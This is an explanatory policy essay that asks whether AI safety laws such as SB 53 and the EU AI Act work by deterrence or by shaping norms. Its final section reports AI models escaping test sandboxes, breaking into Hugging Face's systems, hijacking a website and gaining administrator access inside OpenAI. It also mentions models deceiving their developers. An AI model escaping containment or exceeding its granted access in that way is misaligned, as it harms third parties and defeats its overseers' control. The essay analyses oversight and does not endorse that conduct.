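# Do AI safety rules work by deterrence or by shaping developers' norms?

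## The question, the rules and how to tell the two explanations apart

AI safety rules are laws and voluntary codes that call for AI developers to look for severe dangers in their systems, guard against them, and tell a government or the public what they found. Most of the binding rules date from 2025 or later, and they apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train general AI models with the most computing power. A rule can change a company's conduct by threatening a penalty, or by establishing what people in the industry regard as normal and expected, so that companies comply because their peers do. Lawmakers should focus on larger fines and more investigators if companies comply mainly because they fear penalties, but clear standards that many companies adopt early may matter more if industry expectations are the main reason.

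Anthropic's response to a California law shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. The law, due to take effect on 1 January 2026, required large developers to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. It carried fines of up to $1 million per violation. On 19 December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to set out such plans before the law took effect. The timing suggests that the company was responding to the law, but it had published a similar policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023, and it described much of the new document as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. It may have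 published the framework because it feared the fine, or because publication had become normal among serious developers.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a framework covering its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026) and kept an older voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, for internal practices that go beyond them. Anthropic had also kept its voluntary policy separate five months earlier. Both explanations predict this arrangement. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer would include only promises the company is sure it can keep and leave the ambitious ones elsewhere. A company that cared about good practice for its own sake would also want a policy that goes beyond the legal minimum.

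### Deterrence, norms and two kinds of reputation

Deterrence works when people obey a rule because they expect to lose more than they gain by breaking it. The expected penalty is the probability of being caught and punished multiplied by the severity of the punishment. A social norm is a practice people follow because they believe others in their group follow it and approve of it. Engineers everywhere back up their files, but this is a habit rather than a social norm because they do it mostly to avoid losing the files, not because other engineers approve.

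An expressive effect is a change in conduct caused by a law's message rather than its penalties. It would occur if a developer that had never published a framework read the statute, concluded that publication was now the minimum for a respectable company, and published one, and would have done so even without the penalty clause. Evidence that publication is normal doesn't establish an expressive effect, because the norm may not have come from the law. If Anthropic would have published the same pages had California passed nothing, the law explains none of that publication, though a norm may well explain it.

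Reputation causes more confusion than any other part of the subject because people use the word to cover both lost business and lost standing among peers. A company caught ignoring its own safety policy may lose a contract with a bank or a government, or have to pay more for insurance. These are financial costs, like a fine, so a company that complies to avoid them is responding to deterrence. Researchers at other laboratories may also stop taking the company seriously, and its own staff may be embarrassed at conferences. If it complies to avoid that loss of standing, it is responding to a norm. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the company would still mind if no customer or investor ever heard about the breach. The distinction blurs in hiring, because a researcher who thinks less of a company may decline to work there, and the lost standing then costs the company money.

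Companies may also respond with symbolic compliance, which means producing the documents and offices a rule calls for without changing the conduct it targets. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's assessment of the main developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Published frameworks are therefore a poor measure of whether a company tests its models more carefully than before, even though they are easy to count.

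### The rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

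Large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. The Act does not specify which standards or methods the framework must contain, but a company must follow the ones it sets out (Singer and Phillips-Robins, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, 2025). A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to Singer and colleagues in *Trust but Verify* (2026), the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and gives public bodies the means to check what the companies report.

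All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow, so the theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. The other reportable incidents are harm from a catastrophe (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. The Act did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI that came to light in 2026, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

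The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. It applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the cut to $1 million and the removal of mandatory independent audits among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

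The penalty clause applies only to large developers, which is useful for research, though probably nobody intended that. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new model, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do either.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models and allows much larger fines. It requires technical documentation and a copyright policy, among other things, for general-purpose models, though certain open-source models are exempt from some duties. The most powerful models, generally those trained with more than 10^25 operations, also require evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date, but the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, could investigate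 and fine only from 2 August 2026. Older models have until August 2027. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The Commission can also fine companies for refusing a request for information or for access to a model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

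The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not. Christoph notes that companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information than signatories.

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that four more signatories joined later and that twelve frameworks had been published by December 2025.

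New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but generally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The 72-hour figure comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine such texts by the think tank CSIS. Illinois has since enacted its own law, according to the AEI report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

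California may soon move away from its light approach. In November 2026 the governor's office released recommendations for baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent oversight and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law.

### Four tests

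Four questions about companies' conduct help distinguish deterrence from norms, because the two explanations imply different answers. Asking companies why they complied does not help much, since few would admit to acting only out of fear.

| Question | Prediction if deterrence is at work | Prediction if a norm is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Does conduct change when only the chance of punishment changes? | It improves as the chance rises and slips as it falls | It hardly moves |
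| Does conduct change before penalties exist? | Only as preparation for a known date | Yes, once companies learn what others do and expect |
| Does conduct extend beyond what the law covers? | It stops near the legal boundary | It carries over to models, incidents and companies outside the boundary |
| Does conduct last after enforcement fades? | It decays as companies notice | It persists while peers keep to it |

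On 2 August 2026, the EU's power to fine companies took effect, while the duties on new models stayed the same. This is close to an experiment on the chance of punishment, and a sharp improvement in conduct around that date would point to deterrence. OpenAI's legal framework, which is also its public summary under the EU code, appeared about nine weeks earlier, which fits that explanation. But everybody knew the date in advance, so any improvement would be spread over the preceding months. During those months, models were also becoming more dangerous, which gave companies other reasons to take care.

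The same foresight makes early compliance hard to interpret. Anthropic published its compliance framework thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, when it could not yet be fined. This is not evidence of a norm, because a company that feared the fine would also have prepared its framework in advance. The frameworks published in 2023 are better evidence, because no law anywhere penalised companies for lacking one. But CSIS recalls that OpenAI was publicly calling for licences for powerful models that year, while the EU was rushing to extend its AI Act to them. Companies may have published their frameworks to prevent or shape a law. Researchers call a credible threat of state action behind voluntary rules a "regulatory backstop", and the early frameworks may have had one.

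There are several ways to check whether developers do more than SB 53 compels them to. One is to see whether developers with revenues under $500 million, who face no fine, report incidents as promptly as those who can be fined. Another is to see whether any developers report incidents involving less powerful models, which the Act encourages but does not require. If they do, that would favour norms, but with some caution, because there are other reasons to go further than the law. A company that expects to pass $500 million next year has reason to behave as if it already had, and a company that sells in Europe, where the heavier duties begin at a tenth of California's computing threshold, may find it cheaper to run one procedure for everything.

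No AI safety law is old enough to show what happens when enforcement fades, so for now that evidence has to come from other fields. Evidence from AI could arrive sooner than expected, because the Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws, and California's SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict. If Congress did so, SB 53's penalties would end, and anyone could see whether developers cut back their safety frameworks. Some of what remained would be due to inertia, since companies that have hired compliance teams tend to keep using them.

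### Why the answer is likely to be mixed

The largest obstacle to telling the two explanations apart is that lawmakers copied their rules from the industry. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature said major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", but complained that not all of them reported enough. CSIS finds the same pattern across American states, where bills that mirrored industry practice passed and more demanding ones failed. When a law requires what most of its targets already do, high compliance is close to guaranteed and is weak evidence for either mechanism. Compliance with duties that companies weren't already meeting would be more informative. One possible example is the requirement that large developers send the state a summary of risks from models in internal use, by default every three months. But those summaries are confidential,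 so outsiders cannot tell how seriously companies take them.

People within the same company may also have different concerns. The general counsel may think about the attorney general while the researchers who run the tests think about colleagues at other laboratories, and the resulting framework reflects both.

The two mechanisms can also depend on each other. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) argued that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic stood to gain from this argument, since it already met most of the requirements and its rivals would have to keep up, but the logic is sound. A company may be willing to follow a costly practice as long as it trusts its competitors to do the same, and the threat of fining those competitors is one source of that trust. If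 the state then stopped enforcing the law, the company might give up the practice even though it never feared the fine itself. Using the first question in the table, we would attribute its earlier conduct to deterrence alone, although that conduct rested partly on a norm.

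## How penalties change what a company does

Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the theory of deterrence its standard economic form in a 1968 essay, which reappeared in a collection as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility (how much the person values each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) is higher than that of any other use of the same time and resources. The expected utility of an offence is

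EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the offender's gain from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the value the offender places on a given amount of money. The offender keeps Y minus f if convicted, and all of Y otherwise.

The formula becomes simpler for a risk-neutral offender, who values every dollar equally and so cares only about averages. The expected gain is then Y − p × f, and the offence pays if Y is larger than p × f. For a company, the gain from breaking a rule is usually the cost it avoids by not complying. Adding the other losses it might suffer gives a rule for when it will comply:

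C < p × F + L

C is the cost of complying, including lost sales. F is the fine and p is the probability that a regulator catches the company and fines it, so the expected penalty is p × F. L is the sum of the other losses from breaking the rule, such as cancelled contracts, each weighted by its probability.

In Becker's full model, the number of offences depends on a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to break the law, as well as on punishment. Becker noted that education might make people more law-abiding. A norm can therefore count in the same calculation as another disadvantage of breaking the rule, so a company whose conduct fits the model may still be following a norm.

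### A two-week delay

Suppose a large developer's safety framework requires a test that needs two more weeks, and the company is deciding whether to release its new model before the test is finished. Releasing it early would violate SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Assume it would also violate the EU's requirement that developers evaluate the most powerful models.

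This example applies real legal caps to two invented companies. One has annual revenue of $520 million, just above SB 53's $500 million threshold, and the other has $26 billion. By waiting, each would permanently lose profits worth 10 percent of two weeks' revenue. The calculation covers a single violation, ignores other losses (L = 0) and treats one euro as one dollar.

| | Smaller developer | Larger developer |
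|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue (invented) | $520 million | $26 billion |
| Cost of the delay (invented) | $2 million | $100 million |
| Maximum fine under SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of punishment needed under SB 53 | Above 100%, so impossible | Above 100%, so impossible |
| Maximum fine under the EU's AI Act | $15.6 million | $780 million |
| Chance of punishment needed under the AI Act | 13% | 13% |

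SB 53's fine would not deter either company from skipping the test, even if punishment were certain. The maximum fine equals about 17 hours of revenue for the smaller developer and 20 minutes for the larger one. The cap applies to each violation, so a company that broke several duties at once could pay more. But the larger developer would have to commit over a hundred violations before the fines exceeded the cost of waiting.

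The EU's maximum fine grows with the company, so the same 13 percent chance of punishment would deter both. But that maximum, 3 percent of annual turnover, is only about eleven days' revenue. If a rival's launch raised the cost of the delay from a tenth of two weeks' revenue to half, the chance of punishment would have to reach 64 percent. Actual fines may also be well below the maximum. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the EU's fining power, requires the Commission to consider an infringement's nature, gravity and duration. If the company expected a fine of a quarter of the maximum, the required chance of punishment would rise from 13 to 51 percent.

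SB 53's capped fine is a stronger deterrent when compliance costs little. Writing and publishing a safety framework might take $200,000 of staff time (also an invented figure), so a 20 percent chance of the maximum fine would be enough to make publication worthwhile. The chance of detection is much higher than that, since anyone can check a large developer's website for a framework. Deterrence under SB 53 should therefore produce published documents more reliably than finished tests, and a company that fears only the fine may choose symbolic compliance.

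The $10 million maximum penalty in an earlier draft of SB 53 would have deterred the smaller developer if the chance of punishment was above 20 percent, but it would still have been too small to deter the larger one. Under SB 1047, a broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, penalties could have reached 10 percent of a model's computing costs for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a hypothetical model with $1 billion in computing costs, the first fine could have been $100 million, the same amount the larger developer would lose by waiting.

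Under SB 53, the developer can also legally avoid the delay by rewriting its framework to remove the test. A larger fine for breaking the framework would make this option more attractive, unless the law also set minimum requirements for the framework's contents.

Orders to withdraw a model can cost more than any of these fines. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that ignores the request. Suppose the larger developer earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU, all of it from the model in question. Withdrawal would cost it $125 million in sales each week, and the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine in just over six weeks. If it expected a 10 percent chance of losing those sales for eight weeks, the expected loss would be $100 million, enough to cancel the gain from skipping the test even without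 a fine.

Withdrawal also takes away the sales that the company broke the rule to win, and customers may not return after switching to a rival. But regulators may hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals and businesses depend on, and the threat will do little to deter a company that expects them to hesitate. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, but the emergency shutdown power that the governor's office has recommended would add a threat like withdrawal.

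### Certainty and severity

In Becker's model, a risk-neutral company should respond the same way to a 50 percent chance of a $2 million fine as to a 10 percent chance of a $10 million fine, because the expected penalty is $1 million in both cases. Offenders who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment, while those who dislike risk respond more to a larger punishment. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believed the chance of punishment mattered more than its size, and inferred that, if they were right, offenders must on balance like risk.

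In this model, catching offenders uses up police and court time, while a fine only transfers money. If offenders were risk-neutral, the cheapest policy for a government would therefore be to catch very few and fine them enormous sums. AI laws do not allow this, because they cap fines, and the EU also requires fines to be proportionate. Once a fine is at its maximum, a regulator can increase the expected penalty only by catching more violations.

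Later research supports the judges' view. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, cite a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, which found that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. They conclude that governments may gain more from investing in monitoring than from raising the maximum fines for AI companies. However, much of the research on certainty concerns street crime by individuals, and NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* cautions against assuming that it applies to companies. The same article notes that would-be offenders largely underestimate their chance of being caught.

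There is still good reason to expect certainty to matter to companies, because executives can look up the maximum fine but have to guess how likely they are to pay it. If no regulator has ever brought a case, they may reasonably guess that the chance is close to zero, and doubling the maximum would then change very little. A well-publicised case could raise every company's estimate at once, which is why Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that such cases may matter more for their effect on other companies than for their effect on the defendant.

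But the certainty of being caught cannot make up for a fine that is smaller than the gain from breaking the rule. Even if California hired enough investigators to catch every skipped test, both companies in the example would save money by skipping the test.

### Why the threat may fail

Regulators cannot punish violations they do not see. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that it is fairly easy to check whether a company has submitted a model for review, but much harder to check whether its internal safety practices match its public promises. The test in the example is hard to check because an outsider may never learn that the company cut it short. SB 53 tries to address this by protecting employees who report violations to the attorney general and by requiring large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. A company that trusts its staff to keep quiet may still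 think it is very unlikely to be caught.

Food labelling shows that a legal duty may have little effect when nobody checks compliance. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped verifying labels by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

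Companies may also expect legal proceedings to delay a fine, which makes it a weaker deterrent. Before it fines a developer, the European Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the company a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These protections are sensible, but they take time. If the larger developer expected to pay the $780 million in three years and discounted future costs by 15 percent a year (both invented assumptions), the fine would be equivalent to paying about $513 million today. The chance of punishment needed to deter the developer would rise from 13 to about 20 percent.

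The problem is worse if a company believes the next few months will decide who leads the market. It may expect either to be rich enough to pay any fine or to have failed before the fine arrives. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that penalties imposed after the event may also come too late to help victims when harm spreads quickly.

The person who decides to break a rule may not be the one who pays the penalty. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) notes that managers who break the law for their company's benefit may gain indirectly through promotions or bonuses. Suppose the larger developer faces a 30 percent chance of the maximum EU fine. Its expected penalty is $234 million, so the company should accept the delay, which costs $100 million. But a manager who will receive a $2 million bonus for launching on time and faces no personal penalty may still want to release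 the model. Shareholders would pay most of the fine, perhaps after the manager has left.

A larger fine influences managers only if the board makes them bear some of the loss, for example by cancelling bonuses after a violation. This matters less where managers own a large stake in the company, because the fine then reduces their own wealth. SB 53 fines the developer, and Article 101 of the EU AI Act fines the provider of the model, so both leave it to the company to penalize its managers.

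### When disclosure costs more than the fine

Some companies may break a disclosure law because honest disclosure would expose them to greater liability under other laws. Shen and colleagues make this argument about AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, including whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information. An honest answer could help an author or a privacy regulator build a case against the developer. The developer may then reasonably choose to risk punishment for saying too little rather than risk larger claims, or even criminal penalties, under copyright and privacy law.

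In the formula, this greater risk of being sued is part of C, the cost of complying. Suppose an honest summary raises the chance of a $100 million copyright judgment by one percentage point (invented figures). The expected cost of disclosure is then $1 million. AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it, and Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Even if punishment were certain, the state would have to prove 400 violations at the maximum penalty to match that $1 million.

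Private lawsuits add little pressure. A plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must show a financial loss caused by the failure to disclose, and can win only restitution or a court order. An author with a good copyright claim has more reason to sue over the copying itself. It is also hard to tell from a finished model whether a summary is accurate, since a model can be trained on a book without ever reproducing it. A company might therefore nominally comply by using a phrase such as "publicly available online content", which gives an author almost no useful information.

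Shen and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure how many developers have withheld information for this reason. A lawsuit may uncover the training data anyway, and a developer that hid it could then look worse in court. Still, the incentives they describe could keep larger fines alone from producing honest disclosure. Lawmakers can also reduce the risks of being honest. The California Legislature did some of this in SB 53 by exempting incident reports and assessments of internal risks from the state's public records law, so that a company can report a problem to officials without making the report public. The Act also does not penalize false statements about risk if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

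### Evidence from companies

The best evidence that companies respond to a threat comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases about serious violators to local newspapers and trade publications, generally when a penalty exceeded $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. Workplaces with penalties just above and just below it were probably very similar, but OSHA publicised only those above it, so Johnson could attribute later differences between the two groups' neighbours to the press releases. OSHA had not announced the policy (Johnson 2014, an earlier version of the paper), so employers probably learned of it only from a press release. Unlike AI developers with SB 53, they could not prepare in advance.

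After a press release, similar workplaces within about three miles had 73 percent fewer violations. Other research had found that an ordinary inspection led to 48 percent fewer violations at the inspected workplace itself, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the improvement from one press release. The fines were usually small, averaging $4,600 according to IDP's summary of the study, *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*

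The neighbours improved although OSHA had not raised the fines they faced. Some may have concluded that inspections were becoming more likely, but Johnson's evidence points mainly to fear of costly reactions from workers. Workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions, probably because bad publicity helped workers demand changes and unions gave them the power to insist. In the formula, the press releases raised L more than p × F. This is still deterrence, because employers were avoiding a cost. If they had mainly been acting out of shame in front of other employers, those in areas with weak unions should have improved too.

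Publicity might work less well on frontier developers because the press already scrutinizes them constantly, and one more critical article may add little. Few have a union that could use bad publicity to demand changes. Researchers who could leave for a rival may have similar power, but only if they care about the violation and have somewhere better to go.

Reviews of the wider research find much weaker effects. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis that pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. It compared laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Punishment alone had no significant effect on companies. Regulatory policy was the only single approach that had a significant effect, and its results varied with the type of study and how researchers measured the effect. Combined approaches consistently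 reduced offending among both individuals and companies.

In the earlier and fuller report by Simpson and colleagues, the effect of punishment is uncertain. Across ten estimates from studies that compared companies at a single point in time, the average correlation between punishment and lower offending was 0.083, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.18, which is compatible with either no effect or a modest one. For combined approaches, the average of six estimates was 0.114, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.22. Only the second result is statistically significant, but the two estimates are close and their intervals mostly overlap, so the data don't show that combining approaches works much better than punishment alone.

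It is also hard to separate cause from effect in many of these studies. Regulators tend to punish the companies that break the most rules, so heavily punished companies are often frequent offenders, which could hide a real deterrent effect. Other weaknesses bias the results toward finding an effect, since Simpson and colleagues found that less rigorous designs were more likely to show one. Johnson's cutoff avoids much of this trouble, so that one study deserves considerable weight, though it tested publicity rather than larger fines.

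Small fines may explain some of the weak results. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a handbook chapter that relies heavily on a meta-analysis of this research, concludes that fines seem to work only in the short term and only when they are very high. This is roughly what Becker's model predicts if most fines are smaller than the gain from breaking the rule. It also qualifies the advice to favour certainty over severity, because raising the chance of catching violators does little good if the fine is too small to matter.

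Schell-Busey and colleagues suggest that regulators combine consistent inspections with education or cooperation with the industry. Such a programme may work because inspections raise the chance of punishment, but inspectors also explain what the rules require and what a well-run company does. If offending then falls, researchers cannot tell from that alone how much of the fall is due to fear of punishment.

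## What enforcement against AI developers has changed so far

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

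OpenAI nevertheless told the public what had happened, let in outside investigators and later asked California to strengthen the law. Fear of a fine under SB 53 does not explain the public disclosure well. Even if OpenAI's lawyers had worried that the duty to report applied, the company could have met it with a confidential report to the state.

### Why OpenAI disclosed the attack

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face had already reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that someone would eventually trace the attack. A company that expects exposure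 has a financial reason to admit responsibility, because customers and investors are likely to react worse to a cover-up than to the incident.

An earlier incident supports this explanation. In May, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision at each step) hijacked a German website, and the public learned of it months later from Reuters. If OpenAI disclosed such incidents on principle, it should have disclosed that one too, unless it did not know about it, which may well be the case. California's attorney general has since accused OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that its agents had escaped.

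Other evidence points towards a norm of disclosure. On 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic had already disclosed that its Mythos model broke out of an isolated system during a test in April, so OpenAI was following a rival's precedent. But when KQED published its report in July, only those two companies had publicly disclosed such failures. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not, though KQED points out that they may have had failures to disclose. Meta publicised an incident of its own later in the summer.

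OpenAI's first account of the attack did not satisfy people in the industry. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, as saying that OpenAI should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the attack. Within days, Hugging Face published a 23-page report to which OpenAI had contributed. OpenAI added seven points to its own account and promised a fuller one after an internal review. Fortune (2026) described significant pressure on the company from security researchers and executives. Members of Congress also demanded key records but had little success, which makes it harder to attribute the later disclosures to fear of the government. But the pressure from peers made national news, where customers could see it, so OpenAI may have been protecting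 its sales as much as its standing among researchers.

OpenAI also faced legal risks outside SB 53. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, if a foreign state had carried it out deliberately. OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. In Europe, the duty to report serious incidents already applied to the most powerful models, and the European Commission gained the power to issue fines twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. These risks gave OpenAI more reason to be candid with officials than with everybody else.

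Legal risk probably also limited what OpenAI was willing to reveal. It gave METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, access to investigate the incident, and they published their findings in late August. According to Mission Local, the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them, all of which a plaintiff would want to know. A company worried about lawsuits would have set very similar terms, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for the limits, such as protecting trade secrets or getting a report out quickly.

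OpenAI most likely made the first disclosure because it expected someone to identify its models. Pressure from other developers and security researchers then seems to have led it to disclose more detail, though not about its own mistakes. There is little sign that penalties for failing to disclose influenced the company, and the threat of other penalties may have led it to disclose less.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

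On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that no major AI laboratory had previously called for changes to the law.

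OpenAI might have made this request because it had come to accept monitoring as basic good practice, or because it had already paid for monitoring and wanted its rivals to pay too. It said its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and had caused great cost and delay to its research. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the proposal could protect established developers by raising costs for smaller ones, but that its protections might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself had warned the governor in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

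The request also helped OpenAI to show regulators and investors that it took the attack seriously. But its attitude to state laws had begun to soften by 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the breach, when its chief global affairs officer praised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common baseline (Lehane (2026), *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). By 9 September, OpenAI was calling for mandatory national requirements (Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Asking for new duties commits a company to much more than praising existing laws does, so the incident probably did change OpenAI's position.

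By then OpenAI had also paused some internal work on a coming model, Astra. The pause began in August and was to last until the company could put stronger security controls in place. It came before the state announced a formal investigation, and no law set a penalty for continuing the work. But the pause need not reflect a norm either. According to the attorney general, swarms of OpenAI's own agents had gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. Any company would want to prevent that, whatever regulators or peers thought.

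### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, as his office reported in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, and his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading its customers and the public about those safeguards.

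During the investigation, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, it refused to give detailed information about all of those incidents and answered the subpoenas with public material, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the complaint is accurate, legal compulsion led OpenAI to disclose the number of incidents, which months of pressure from peers had not done, but very little of the detail that would help other developers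 avoid the same failures.

Bonta's case against OpenAI rests on general law and does not seek an SB 53 penalty as a separate claim. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute but not SB 53, and press accounts describe the same two claims. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and made misleading statements about safety. Both allegations resemble conduct that SB 53 punishes, although the Act applies only to a company's safety framework, not to all its internal policies.

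General law offers the state more remedies than SB 53 would. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. In Becker's terms, giving up the profits would remove the offender's gain, Y, which a capped fine leaves mostly untouched. A developer that looked only at SB 53 would therefore underestimate what it could lose. But general law provides little guidance in advance. No statute specifies how secure a test environment must be to avoid becoming a public nuisance, and a court may take years to decide.

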